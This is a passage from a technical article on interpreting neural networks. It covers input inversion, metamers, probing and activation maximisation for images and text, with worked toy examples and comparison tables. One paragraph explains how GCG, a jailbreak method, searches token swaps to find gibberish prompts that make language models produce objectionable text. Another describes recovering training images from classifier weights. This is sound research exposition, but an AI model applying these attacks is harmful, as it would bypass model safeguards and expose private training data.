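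Other comparisons in the paper are weaker evidence. In the later layers, noise tolerance was higher for photographs that VGG19 classified correctly than for those it misclassified, but there were only eight of each. Images of random noise had a tolerance of zero in every layer. The researchers connect this to what VGG19 has learned, but their prior favours smooth images and may have prevented the reconstruction of random noise whatever the code contained.

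How easily a method recovers something also matters. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input from a code. A linear probe can only add up activations with different weights, so whatever it recovers is in a form that the network's next layer could easily pick up. But Barez and colleagues caution that a probe for parts of speech may be detecting how common a word is, because the two are correlated, and that a flexible enough probe can score well by exploiting noise in codes that lack the information.

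Training also leaves traces of individual images in a network's weights. Recovering these is a different problem from inverting a code, which may come from an input the network has never seen. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) used only the weights to recover many of the training images of small classifiers, each trained on 500 images to separate two classes. Long training pushes the weights of such a classifier towards a sum, θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ), in which xᵢ is a training image, yᵢ is its label (1 or −1), ∇Φ is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, and λᵢ is zero except for images closest to the boundary between the classes. The method searches for images that satisfy this equation, so it can recover only the ones closest to the boundary. *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) extended it to more classes,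 and *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (2025) reconstructed images from a network trained on 100 of them, using its initial weights in the last layer as well as its final weights. Priors matter here too, because many sets of images can satisfy the equation. In *No Prior, No Leakage*, Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) proved that if the training images do not span the whole space of possible inputs, infinitely many other sets satisfy it equally well, some of them arbitrarily far from the real one.

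### Finding different inputs with the same code

Researchers can also use inversion to find what a network discards, by looking for different inputs that share a code. Finding such inputs supports a firmer conclusion than a successful reconstruction does. If two images have the same code in a layer that all information must pass through, the differences between them cannot affect how the network classifies them.

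In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) call such inputs model metamers, after the term for physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart. They started from random noise and changed it until its code closely matched that of a photograph, deliberately using no prior. They accepted a metamer only if the match was far closer than for random pairs of photographs and the network gave both images the same label. About 20 people in each experiment then sorted the metamers into 16 categories.

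People recognised metamers from the early layers of all ten standard vision networks in the main experiments, but did little better than chance on those from the last layers, many of which looked like noise. Two networks that recognise spoken words gave similar results with sounds. Other networks also generally failed to recognise a standard network's late-layer metamers, so much of what that network ignores is specific to it rather than something the task requires it to ignore.

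A reconstruction that looks like a fox can have nearly the same code as an image that looks like static. When Feather and colleagues added a smoothness penalty to the search on AlexNet, people recognised more of the metamers, though still far fewer than natural images. Including images with small alterations designed to fool the network in its training improved recognition more, although people still recognised metamers from late layers less often than natural images.

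Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, looked only at natural images that share a code. They trained a generative model to produce many images for the same code, which share the details the code preserves and differ in those it discards. For FaceNet, a face-recognition network, they generated 250 faces for each of 100 photographs. The variety of the faces grew roughly exponentially with depth. Pose varied more in the deeper layers, as it should in a network that identifies people from any angle, but glasses remained visible in every layer.

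Glasses might have remained merely because the code carries them, so Rombach and colleagues also edited the faces, replacing one attribute at a time with another person's and measuring how far FaceNet's output moved. Changing the glasses moved it by 1.00 on average and changing the gender by 1.06, compared with 0.80 to 0.87 for hair, beard, age and smile. FaceNet may therefore fail to recognise people who put on glasses.

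Their method also showed what information a ResNet-50 classifier keeps. The generative model produced complete objects of the corresponding class when given the classifier's codes for patches of pure texture. It made the original objects unrecognisable when given codes for photographs whose natural textures had been replaced. When the codes came from a ResNet-50 trained on pictures with altered textures, the model recovered the objects from their shapes.

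A shared code proves only that the network discards the difference between those particular inputs. For example, in the made-up network with the single unit u₁ = max(d, g/2), grass makes no difference beside a dog in full view but raises the dog logit when there is no dog. Real searches also match codes only approximately, and a later layer could in principle amplify the small difference that remains.

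### Removing information from the code

To show that a network uses a feature, researchers can remove the information about it from a code, run the remaining layers on the altered code, and measure how the output changes. The removal must leave information about other features intact. In the network with u₁ = 2d − g and u₂ = d − g, a picture with d = 1 and g = 1/2 has the code (1.5, 0.5) and a dog logit of 1. Removing only the grass changes the code to (2, 1), and the logit is still 1. Setting u₂ to zero would also prevent exact recovery of the grass, but it would raise the logit to 1.5, because u₂ carries information about the dog too. Someone who removed the grass this way would wrongly conclude that the network uses it.

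For language models, this kind of test is called amnesic probing. Researchers use probes to find the directions in a code that reveal a property, such as a word's part of speech, then remove those directions and measure how much worse the model predicts words. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts an early finding from such tests that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with the property's importance to the model's task.

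*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) adds a control that removes a comparable amount of random information to see whether that does less damage. With an older removal method, tests on the language model BERT could not establish that the grammatical information mattered. With two newer methods, removing grammatical information consistently did more damage than removing random information.

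The control is important because any change to a prompt will almost surely alter the output, at least slightly. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the injectivity theorem from a model's codes to its output, which means that different prompts almost surely give different probabilities for the next token. Therefore, only the size of the effect can show which features the model relies on.

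Models can also fail to use information that would have given them the right answer. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a language model had to pick the correct value from about 50 candidates. In one test, a linear probe on the final layer still recovered the correct value on 73.9% of the trials where the model picked the wrong one, 37 times as often as chance.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, tested what a code carries and what the output uses, layer by layer. They trained a vision transformer to count between one and ten black shapes on a white grid. The transformer computes a vector of activations for each patch of the image, plus an extra vector, called CLS, that gathers information for the answer. To test what the vectors carry, they trained linear probes to read the total count from individual vectors. To test what the output uses,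 they replaced vectors with the corresponding ones from an image with a different count and checked whether the answer changed.

In the final layers, probes read the count from the vectors at the shapes' positions with more than 90% accuracy, but replacing those vectors no longer changed the answer. Probes could also read the count from the CLS vector with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but replacing that vector changed the answer only in the final layers.

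At the shapes' positions in the middle layers, by contrast, probes recovered the count poorly, but the vectors there still affected the answer. When Huang and Chang took the vector of one shape from an image with two shapes and put it into an image with only that shape, the network answered "two". They suggest that later layers were still collecting partial information about the count from these positions. So a feature that a probe or an inversion recovers only faintly may still strongly influence the output.

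## How does activation maximisation make an image or a text, and what do its added constraints contribute?

Because activation maximisation has no target code, researchers can't check its result by re-encoding it, as they can in inversion. The search only has to raise one unit's activation, and a vast number of images do that, so the result depends even more on the prior than in inversion.

### Gradient ascent from noise

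The search usually starts from random noise and repeatedly moves every pixel value a small step along the gradient, which raises the unit's activation. Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* took 2560 steps. The procedure works for a single neuron, a channel across the whole image or a logit. The DeepDream pictures of 2015 came from raising the activations of a whole layer at once.

Without a prior, the search reaches a high activation, but the image is usually unrecognisable. *Feature Visualization* calls the result "a kind of neural network optical illusion", full of fine patterns that don't occur in real life. Changing the step size doesn't help. A long enough search also brings out some of what the unit detects in real images, but the fine patterns still dominate. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues shows an image made this way for CaffeNet's bell pepper logit. It looks like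 noise to people, but CaffeNet classifies it as a bell pepper.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an image has just two components. Let x₁ be the strength of a coarse pattern, such as a gradual change from light to dark, and x₂ the strength of a fine pattern, such as a checkerboard of single pixels. A linear unit has the activation

a = x₁ + 3x₂

The gradient is (1, 3) everywhere, so each step adds three times as much of the fine pattern as of the coarse one. The activation would grow without limit, so the search needs at least a cap on the size of the image. If x₁² + x₂² may not exceed 10, the best image is (1, 3), with an activation of 10. The image (3, 1) is just as large, but its activation is only 6.

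Real images have far more components, and tiny changes to all of them add up. CaffeNet's input has about 155,000 numbers. If a unit summed them with weights of 0.01 and −0.01, raising or lowering each number by 1 on a scale from 0 to 255 could increase the activation by about 1550, and nobody would notice the change. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so positive and negative weights would largely cancel out. A search that starts from a photograph can still increase the activation through many tiny changes. Pictures altered this way are called adversarial examples, and the survey mentions one of a school bus that a network labels an ostrich.

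The network's design also contributes. Many classifiers shrink the image as it passes through the layers, either by applying their weights only at every second position or by merging neighbouring positions. Each of these operations leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, which the search then adds to the image. According to *Feature Visualization*, this is an important part of the explanation but not all of it.

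The noisy images are correct solutions to the optimisation problem, since the unit does respond strongly to them, but they don't show how the unit behaves on photographs. A prior changes the problem from finding the image with the highest activation to finding one with a high activation among images of a kind the researcher chooses.

### Penalties and random movements

The earliest priors were penalties like those in Mahendran and Vedaldi's inversions. The search maximises a(x) − λR(x), where R measures an undesirable property, such as extreme pixel values or roughness, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Some researchers instead blurred the image slightly at every step, which has the same effect as penalising finer patterns more heavily.

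Suppose the penalty in the two-component example is ½(x₁² + k·x₂²), where k sets how much more heavily fine detail is penalised than coarse structure. The best image is (1, 3/k), which is (1, 3) when k = 1 and (1, 1/3) when k = 9. The unit is the same in both cases, but the first image is mostly fine detail and the second is mostly coarse structure. Penalties on fine detail remove genuine edges along with noise, although some filters blur an image while preserving its edges.

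Another approach is to shift, rotate or resize the image slightly at random before each step, which favours patterns that still activate the unit after such changes. Suppose a unit has the weights (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1) on a row of eight pixels. A pattern with the same values gives an activation of 8, but shifting it by one pixel, with the last pixel moving to the front, gives −8, so the average over the two positions is 0. For a unit with the coarser weights (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1), the matching pattern also gives 8, but the same shift gives 4, so the average is 6. Random movements therefore suppress fine patterns without an explicit penalty on them.

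At each step, *Feature Visualization* moved the image slightly, shifting it by up to 16 pixels, resizing it by up to 5%, rotating it by up to 5 degrees and then shifting it again by up to 8 pixels.

Researchers still use both kinds of prior. *SALVE* (2025) combines penalties on size and roughness with random transformations to visualise directions from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a layer's code using a few active directions out of many, in the hope that each direction stands for one feature, which single neurons often do not.

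### Searching through an image generator

Penalties and random movements make small areas of an image look more natural, but they don't give the whole image a natural structure. An image for the bell pepper logit may contain several scattered pieces of pepper instead of one pepper. In 2016, Nguyen and others therefore searched through the inputs of an image generator rather than changing pixels directly, as the survey by Nguyen and colleagues describes.

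The generator is a network that takes a list of 4096 numbers and produces an image. Its training resembled that of Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoders. It learned to reconstruct ImageNet pictures from one of CaffeNet's late layers, with an extra reward for images that a second network could not tell from real ones. To visualise a unit, the search adjusts the 4096 numbers *h* so that the generated image G(h) activates the unit:

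h* = argmax over h of [a(G(h)) − R(h)]

The penalty R keeps the numbers within their usual range. Changing one number alters many pixels at once, so the search can no longer build up noise pixel by pixel.

The resulting images have much more natural colours and overall structure. One question in the survey is whether CaffeNet ever learned what a whole pepper looks like or only learned local details such as shiny green skin. A whole pepper from the generator doesn't show that CaffeNet learned the whole shape, because the generator itself learned to draw objects from ImageNet. The scattered pieces don't show that CaffeNet learned only local details, since the unit might respond very well to a whole pepper that a search over individual pixels fails to assemble.

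There is evidence that the generator doesn't completely determine the image. Nguyen and others trained a version of CaffeNet on pictures with their colour channels in the wrong order, then visualised its units using a generator trained on normal pictures. The images came out in the wrong colours, consistent with the network's training. The generator could also produce blurred and cut-up images. These tests show that some properties of a network can override the generator's bias towards normal pictures, but they don't show which details of a particular image come from the network. The survey concludes that a powerful prior makes misleading pictures more likely.

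### Searching over waves instead of pixels

An image can be described as a sum of waves, from broad, gradual ones to very fine ones. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its peaks). The Fourier transform converts an image into these waves and back again. In 2017, *Feature Visualization* reduced noise without a learned generator by having the search adjust the waves instead of the pixels. It first rescaled the waves so that all frequencies had equal energy. It also replaced red, green and blue with combinations of colours that vary independently of each other in the training images.

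Suppose the coarse component typically varies by 3 in ordinary images and the fine one by 1. In rescaled coordinates, x₁ = 3z₁ and x₂ = z₂, so the activation x₁ + 3x₂ becomes 3z₁ + 3z₂, and its gradient is (3, 3). A step in that direction changes the image by a multiple of (9, 3). The search therefore adds three times as much coarse pattern as fine pattern, whereas a search over the original components does the reverse.

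Rescaling doesn't change which image is best, however. With the penalty ½(x₁² + x₂²), both searches end at (1, 3) if they run long enough. With very small steps, the rescaled search passes through about (0.59, 0.29) on the way. Stopping there gives a mostly coarse picture, so the number of steps can act as a hidden prior.

*Feature Visualization* left open whether rescaling only speeds up the search or also leads it to different images. The results kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, which suggests the searches had not finished. But rescaling also seemed to reduce fine patterns when all the other priors were switched off. Both observations fit the two-component example. Rescaling is still in use. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) applies it, along with two penalties, to directions from a sparse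 autoencoder.

It works less well on newer classifiers, as Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. They used it to make ten images for each of the 1000 ImageNet classes with a vision transformer. On average, these images had much more energy in the fine waves than ImageNet photographs do. Older networks such as VGG did not have this problem, and adding more random transformations did not solve it.

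Their own method, MACO, fixes the magnitude of every wave at its average over natural images and searches only over the phases:

φ* = argmax over φ of E_τ[ a(τ(F⁻¹(r·e^{iφ}))) ], where r = E[|F(x)|] over natural images

F is the Fourier transform, φ holds the phases, and τ is a random transformation. MACO needs only two kinds of transformation, random crops and added noise. Fel and colleagues fixed the magnitudes because experiments on human vision suggest that people recognise objects mainly from phase. The method also records where the gradient was strongest during the search and uses this record to make the other parts of the picture transparent.

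MACO stops the search from filling an image with fine detail, but the image then can't show how much fine detail activates the unit most strongly. In the two-component example, fixing the magnitudes leaves only the sign of each component free. If the ordinary values follow a bell curve, the average magnitudes are about 2.4 and 0.8, and the result is (2.4, 0.8) for every unit with two positive weights. Phases in a real image carry much more information than a sign does, because they determine where edges and shapes appear. But the overall balance between coarse and fine detail comes from the natural images. Later works that use MACO include *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025).

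### Matching real activations instead of maximising

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaces maximisation with a search for an image whose activations, in several of the network's layers, are distributed similarly to those of a set of reference images. The references are random photographs of the class being visualised or, for an internal unit, the patches of training images that activate it most.

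The comparison ignores where in the image the activations occur. Suppose a channel has the activations (3, 0, 4, 1) at four positions in the new image, and its sorted values in the references are typically 0, 0, 1 and 5. VITAL pairs the values by rank, smallest with smallest, which gives the target (1, 0, 5, 0). The search then reduces the mean squared difference, here (4 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.5. An ordinary maximising image often repeats the same pattern everywhere, which would give high values at all four positions. VITAL penalises this because the references have only one high value.

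References for an internal unit can bring in irrelevant features. If a unit detects animals' ears, many of its reference patches may also contain grass, and matching their activations would put grass in the generated image. VITAL therefore weights each activation by its relevance to the unit. It calculates relevance with an existing method that traces the unit's activation back through the network and divides it among the earlier activations that contributed to it. VITAL also adds weak penalties on size and roughness.

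Görgün and colleagues compared class images from several methods. They counted how often the classifier assigned an image to the intended class, and how often CLIP, which was not used to make the images, recognised that class.

| Classifier | Method | Classifier gives the intended class | CLIP recognises the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Fourier (2017) | 21% | 7% |
| ResNet50 | MACO | 29% | 13% |
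| ResNet50 | VITAL | 99.9% | 67% |
| DenseNet121 | Fourier (2017) | 16% | 5% |
| DenseNet121 | MACO | 9% | 9% |
| DenseNet121 | VITAL | 99.9% | 59% |
| ViT-L-16 | Fourier (2017) | 25% | 2% |
| ViT-L-16 | MACO | 44% | 4% |
| ViT-L-16 | VITAL | 99.8% | 68% |

CLIP recognised 65% to 71% of real photographs in the same test, so VITAL's images come close to that rate. Participants in a user study also found VITAL's images easier to understand. The Fourier method and MACO score low in the third column because, although they explicitly raise the logit of the intended class, they can raise the logits of other classes even more.

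VITAL's advantage comes partly from its method. Its images for a class match the activations of photographs of that class, so the classifier should recognise them. The photographs also supply features that the classifier may not need. If every photograph of a fish shows an angler holding it, matching the activations will favour hands whether or not the fish logit depends on them. The images show how the network typically responds to the reference photographs, rather than what raises the unit's activation most.

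### Reweighting ordinary images

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* replaces the single best image with a whole range of images. Let p(x) be the probability of an image among ordinary photographs and s(x) the activation it causes. The new distribution is

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β·s(x))

This distribution is that of ordinary images, reweighted towards those that activate the unit. The probabilities stay the same when β is 0. When β is 1, if one image's activation is 2 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by e², or about 7.4. An image that never occurs among ordinary photographs has zero probability, however strongly it activates the unit.

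This formula follows from requiring q to be the distribution closest to p among all those whose average activation reaches a given level. Closest here means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over images drawn from q.

Suppose that in ordinary images the two components are independent and follow bell curves with mean zero, with a variance of 9 for the coarse one and 1 for the fine one. For the unit with weights (1, 3) and β = 1,

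q(x) ∝ exp(−x₁²/18 − x₂²/2) · exp(x₁ + 3x₂) ∝ exp(−(x₁ − 9)²/18 − (x₂ − 3)²/2)

The reweighted images have mean (9, 3) and the same variances as before. For any other β, the mean is proportional to (9, 3), whereas a size limit alone gave an image proportional to (1, 3). The coarse component is now larger than the fine one, although the unit is three times as sensitive to the fine one.

Both pictures are correct. The images (9, 3) and (1.8, 5.4) both have an activation of 18, and the second is proportional to (1, 3). But the first is about 300 times as probable under the distribution of ordinary images, because large coarse components are common and large fine ones are rare. The reweighted mean shows what ordinary images with a high activation tend to look like, while the size-limited image shows which changes affect the unit most. A reader who took the reweighted mean as a measure of sensitivity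 would wrongly conclude that the unit is more sensitive to the coarse component than to the fine one.

The table below applies three of the priors to units with different weights. It gives only the proportions of the coarse and fine components.

| Weights of the unit | Size limit only | Magnitudes fixed as in MACO | Mean of the reweighted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | (1, 3) | (3, 1) | (9, 3) |
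| (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (27, 1) |
| (1, 9) | (1, 9) | (3, 1) | (9, 9) |

Each number in the last column is the unit's weight multiplied by the variance in ordinary images, so anyone who knows the variances can divide by them to recover the weights. Nobody has such a simple correction for photographs and real networks.

The formula also explains the older penalties. Maximising s(x) − λR(x) finds the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(s(x) − λR(x)), so the penalty stands in for the distribution of ordinary images. A plain size penalty leads to (1, 3) because it treats all components as equally variable. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues interprets earlier methods similarly. It describes an update with three terms, which move the image towards a higher activation, move it towards realistic images and add random noise. Most of the earlier methods omit the noise.

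Without noise, the search finds the most probable image, which may be unlike any typical one. For example, if images have 1000 independent components with mean zero and variance 1, the most probable image has every component at zero and is uniformly grey, but the squared components of a typical image add up to about 1000. Drawing random samples avoids this problem and shows how much the images vary. If we instead choose the dataset examples above some activation threshold, most of them may only just exceed it, so a slightly different threshold can change the selection.

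The paper's sampling method, EnergyDPS, uses a diffusion model as an approximation of p. At each step of removing noise, the model predicts the finished image. EnergyDPS calculates how changing the current noisy image would affect the unit's activation on that predicted image, then changes the noisy image to increase the activation. It needs no extra training but is slower and uses more memory than ordinary maximisation.

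The researchers tested EnergyDPS on 100 randomly chosen features of DINOv3, a recent vision model, using directions from a variant of a sparse autoencoder. They compared it with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt that makes a diffusion model generate activating images. They adjusted all three methods to reach activations comparable to those of the top four ImageNet photographs. Four people who didn't know which method had made the images rated sets of four from 1 to 4 for how clearly they showed a shared meaning. The average was 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer. Two AI models also rated EnergyDPS highest, and the raters' descriptions agreed slightly more with each other for its images than for those of the other methods.

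These ratings measure clarity rather than accuracy. A diffusion model makes clear pictures of recognisable things, and the features had no known correct labels to compare the descriptions with. Because the activations were matched, the clearer pictures did activate the features about as strongly as MACO's. The paper acknowledges that a natural-image prior can miss unnatural patterns that the model responds to. The most obvious example is the noise from an unconstrained search.

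### Searching for text

Plain gradient ascent doesn't work on text because there is nothing halfway between two tokens. A language model first replaces each token with a list of numbers called its embedding. Gradient ascent can adjust those numbers, but the result generally won't be the embedding of any token, and switching to the nearest token may lose much of the activation.

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens whose embeddings are the single numbers 0, 1 and 7, and a unit's activation for an embedding *v* is *v*(6 − *v*). Gradient ascent ends at *v* = 3, where the activation is 9, but the nearest token is 1, where the activation is only 5. Using the gradient to choose a token directly can also mislead. At *v* = 0 the gradient is 6, which predicts a gain of 6 from switching to token 1 and a gain of 42 from switching to token 7. The actual changes are 5 and −7.

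Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a 2023 method for finding prompts that make language models produce objectionable text, uses the gradient only to shortlist token replacements. It estimates the effect of every possible replacement at every position, runs the model on a random selection of the most promising ones, and keeps the best prompt. It repeats this many times. The resulting prompts are usually gibberish that mixes languages, punctuation and fragments of words.

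Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, added a prior that favours fluent text. Their method, evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO), maximises

L(t) = f(t) − λ · C(t)

where f(t) is the activation for the prompt t. C(t) is its cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability) over its tokens, with the probabilities coming from a language model that predicts each token from those before it. If every token has a probability of 1 in 40, the cross-entropy is about 3.7, which is the average they measured for 12-token passages of ordinary text. Gibberish has a much higher value.

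This penalty plays the same role as p(x) for images. If p(t) is the probability the model assigns to the whole prompt of *n* tokens, then C(t) = −log p(t)/n, and maximising L(t) is the same as maximising p(t) · exp(β·f(t)) with β = n/λ. The search is therefore for the most probable prompt in a distribution of ordinary text, reweighted towards text that activates the unit. Raising λ gives more fluent prompts but weaker activations.

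Thompson and colleagues had no rule for choosing λ in advance, so EPO keeps eight prompts and uses a different value for each, from 0.1 to 10. In each of 300 rounds, it makes 32 variants of every prompt by replacing one token and selects the best prompt for each value of λ. Every 30 rounds, it discards all but one prompt, because the search tends to get stuck. Researchers can then look through prompts that range from fluent to strongly activating.

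EPO was applied to Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters. One neuron in layer 10 responded strongly to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.", to the Spanish word "ejemplo" and to the misspelling "exmaple". Combinations such as "ie example" also activated it strongly, though they would be hard to find in a collection of real text. At a cross-entropy of about 4, EPO's prompts had activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the best examples from 500 million tokens of text. But the highest activation varied from 2.4 to 10.2 across 60 runs with different random starts, so a weak result from a single run may be due to the starting point rather than the neuron.

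In another test, EPO searched for prompts whose codes aligned with random directions in the model's layers. Without a limit on cross-entropy, it found stronger alignment than a scan of 100 million tokens of real text, but the scan did slightly better when cross-entropy was limited to 6. So for these directions, EPO's advantage came from text that people would be unlikely to write.

### Does fluency make prompts clearer?

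*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tested methods on 205 sparse-autoencoder directions from Gemma 2 2B and a Llama model. The directions differed in how often they were active, how many different words activated them, and whether they responded to single tokens or long passages. The comparison included only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. EPO reached a higher activation than the best known dataset example for 95% of the directions. GPT-4o was given the dataset examples and a description of the direction, but had no access to the model's activations. It beat the best known example for 17% of the directions.

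They also developed two extensions of EPO to help it make progress when no single replacement improves a prompt. In one, GPT-4o rewrites the current prompts every 50 rounds. In the other, a language model that can fill gaps in the middle of a text rewrites parts of the prompts every 15 rounds, keeping the most activating tokens. The second did slightly better and beat plain EPO on 60% of the directions. The prompts could also correct misleading descriptions. For example, they showed that one direction responded mostly to the number "1", which its published description had missed.

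EPO beat GCG on 92% of the directions in this comparison, but most of GCG's prompts were too garbled to fall within the permitted fluency range. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) compared activations without a limit on fluency, using 486 sparse-autoencoder directions in Gemma 2 2B, 81 from each of six layers, and GCG beat EPO.

They also tested BEAST, which uses no gradients and builds prompts from tokens to which the model assigns high probability, and their own method, ADAPT. ADAPT starts much like BEAST but can also insert tokens in the middle of a prompt. It then improves the prompts with a mixture of gradient-based and high-probability token replacements. It keeps three groups of prompts separate so that they don't all become variations of one prompt. The table gives the share of directions on which the method in each row reached a higher activation than the method in each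 column.

| | ADAPT | GCG | BEAST | EPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | – | 70% | 84% | 79% |
| GCG | 30% | – | 56% | 63% |
| BEAST | 13% | 44% | – | 50% |
| EPO | 21% | 37% | 50% | – |

GCG did better than BEAST in the early layers and slightly worse in the last ones, which helps to explain why combining the two works well in all layers. GCG's gradient estimates were unreliable. Replacements that improved a prompt were spread almost evenly through its ranking, although those near the top accounted for a large share of the total improvement.

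Three raters, one of them an author of the paper, judged prompts for 60 directions to test whether fluent prompts are easier to understand. Fifty directions came from the last three layers and were mostly hard to activate. The other ten had prompts that activated them more strongly than the best dataset example did. For each direction, the raters saw a prompt from GCG, one from GCG with a fluency penalty and one from ADAPT, in random order. They gave a score of 1 if they saw no pattern and 5 if the pattern was obvious and matched the dataset examples.

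The fluency penalty did not make GCG's prompts significantly clearer. Activation mattered more, as the prompts' ratings rose with it (correlation 0.645), and the vast majority of prompts that beat the best dataset example were easy to interpret. In a separate test with four penalty strengths, stronger penalties led to lower activations. ADAPT's prompts were rated significantly higher than GCG's. ADAPT also has a fluency penalty, but it applies most of it late in the search and differs from GCG in several other ways, so its higher ratings are not evidence that fluency helps.

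The raters also saw the dataset examples and the researchers' written explanation of each direction, so they were judging whether a prompt fitted a known pattern, which is easier than discovering an unknown one. The ratings also covered only one strength of the penalty. Still, the result suggests that text needs a prior less than images do, because a token is often a word or a recognisable part of one, while a single pixel means nothing to a reader. When Cardoso and colleagues searched for a prompt that activated both a direction for Marvel films and one for magnets, ADAPT produced an ungrammatical prompt containing "Stark magnet"; Stark is the surname of a Marvel hero.

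## Can a maximising image show everything a unit responds to?

When we read a maximising image as a picture of what a unit detects, we assume that no very different input activates the unit about as strongly, and that everything in the picture belongs to one feature. We also assume that nothing important suppresses the unit, and that we can predict its response to other images from its response to this one. Any of these assumptions can fail, even when the image is clear and the search has worked perfectly.

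### Several forms of one thing

One of the made-up networks from earlier had a unit that computed max(g, c), where *g* and *c* are the amounts of grass and green carpet in a picture. Suppose a search starts at g = 0.3 and c = 0.2. Only the larger amount affects the output, so the gradient for carpet is zero, and the search raises *g* to 1 while *c* stays at 0.2. The result is a picture of a lawn, with no sign that a carpet would activate the unit just as strongly.

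Repeating the search from different noise may not reveal other patterns a unit responds to, since most of Erhan and colleagues' random starts led to the same pattern. In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues instead made starting images from training photographs. For each class, they took about 1300 photographs and recorded their codes in a late layer of CaffeNet. They reduced each code from 4096 numbers to two, keeping similar codes close together, and divided the resulting map into ten clusters. They then averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster and started a search from each average.

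For the bell pepper logit, the method's images included a single red pepper on a white background, a group of red peppers, and green peppers on the plant. For the grocery store logit, it produced rows of fruit, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front seen from the car park. CaffeNet classified two of the grocery store images as custard apple and fig, and ranked grocery store second for both. Nguyen and colleagues also applied the method to internal units, using the 1000 photographs that activated each unit most. They saw no noticeable variety in the first two layers and increasing variety from the third layer onwards.

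The method can still miss forms that matter. The user has to choose the number of clusters, and searches from very different images sometimes end in the same place. For one internal unit, searches starting from a white photocopier and from a truck both produced a yellow dog. A search for the bell pepper logit that started from a stuffed pepper produced a whole one. CaffeNet may never have learned to connect stuffing with the class, or whole peppers may be so common in the training data that the search moves towards them. A missing form is therefore only weak evidence that the unit doesn't respond to it. The forms that do appear also depend partly on the photographs, because each search starts with their average colours and layout.

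*Feature Visualization* gets variety without choosing starting photographs. It creates several images at once and penalises them for resembling each other:

maximise Σ_a s(x_a) − λ · Σ_{a≠b} cos(G_a, G_b)

Here s(x_a) is the activation for image *a*, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. G_a is a table with one entry for every pair of channels in a layer. We compute each entry by multiplying the two channels' activations at each position and adding up the products. The table records which channels are active together but not where, so moving an object across the picture does not count as variety.

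This penalty produced the additional images that changed the interpretation of the unit from a dog's head to fur. For another unit, the images showed several kinds of ball. But the images can differ in ways unrelated to the unit. In the example of grass and carpet, the search could reduce the penalty by adding a sky to one of two lawns. *Feature Visualization* reports that unrelated details such as eyes sometimes appear, and that the images do not separate footballs neatly from golf or tennis balls.

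When several searches give different images, keeping only the one with the highest activation can discard useful information. If the made-up unit computed max(g, 0.9c), for example, this rule would always discard the carpet. It may not even select the clearest image, as Bladon and Bent (2026) found in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*. TRIBE v2 is a network that predicts, from what a person sees, the brain activity a scanner would measure. Bladon and Bent searched for still images that maximised the predicted activity of seven brain regions, with five random starts for each.

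One of the regions was the fusiform face area, which responds more to faces than to other objects. All five images for it contained facial features such as eyes or the ridge of a nose, but the image with the clearest face did not have the highest activation. The highest predicted activity was 0.339, more than four times the 0.080 for a photograph of a real face.

Bladon and Bent recommend looking at all the images and choosing a representative one by eye, which works best when the researcher already knows what to look for. They also tested a region that responds to scenes and buildings, and all five starting points produced parallel lines. They declined to interpret the lines as scenes, and someone who did not already know what the region responds to could hardly have guessed it from the lines.

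### Unrelated features in one unit

Red and green peppers are forms of the same thing, but *Feature Visualization* also shows a neuron whose images include cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. It can be hard to tell whether features are unrelated. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, a neuron in a late layer produced what looked like a mixture of a turtle and a scuba diver, and the photographs that activated it most also included whales and sharks. The neuron may respond to anything underwater, or the clusters may have mixed several separate features, and two further methods did not settle the question.

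A common explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature has its own combination of neurons, and the combinations overlap. The overlap causes little interference if only a few features are present at once.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, u₁ = cat + car and u₂ = cat + book, where each word stands for an amount between 0 and 1. Both neurons are polysemantic, but three new units can separate the features:

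- z_cat = max(0, u₁ + u₂ − 1)
- z_car = max(0, u₁ − u₂)
- z_book = max(0, u₂ − u₁)

| Picture | u₁ | u₂ | z_cat | z_car | z_book |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Book | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Car and book | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat, car and book | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

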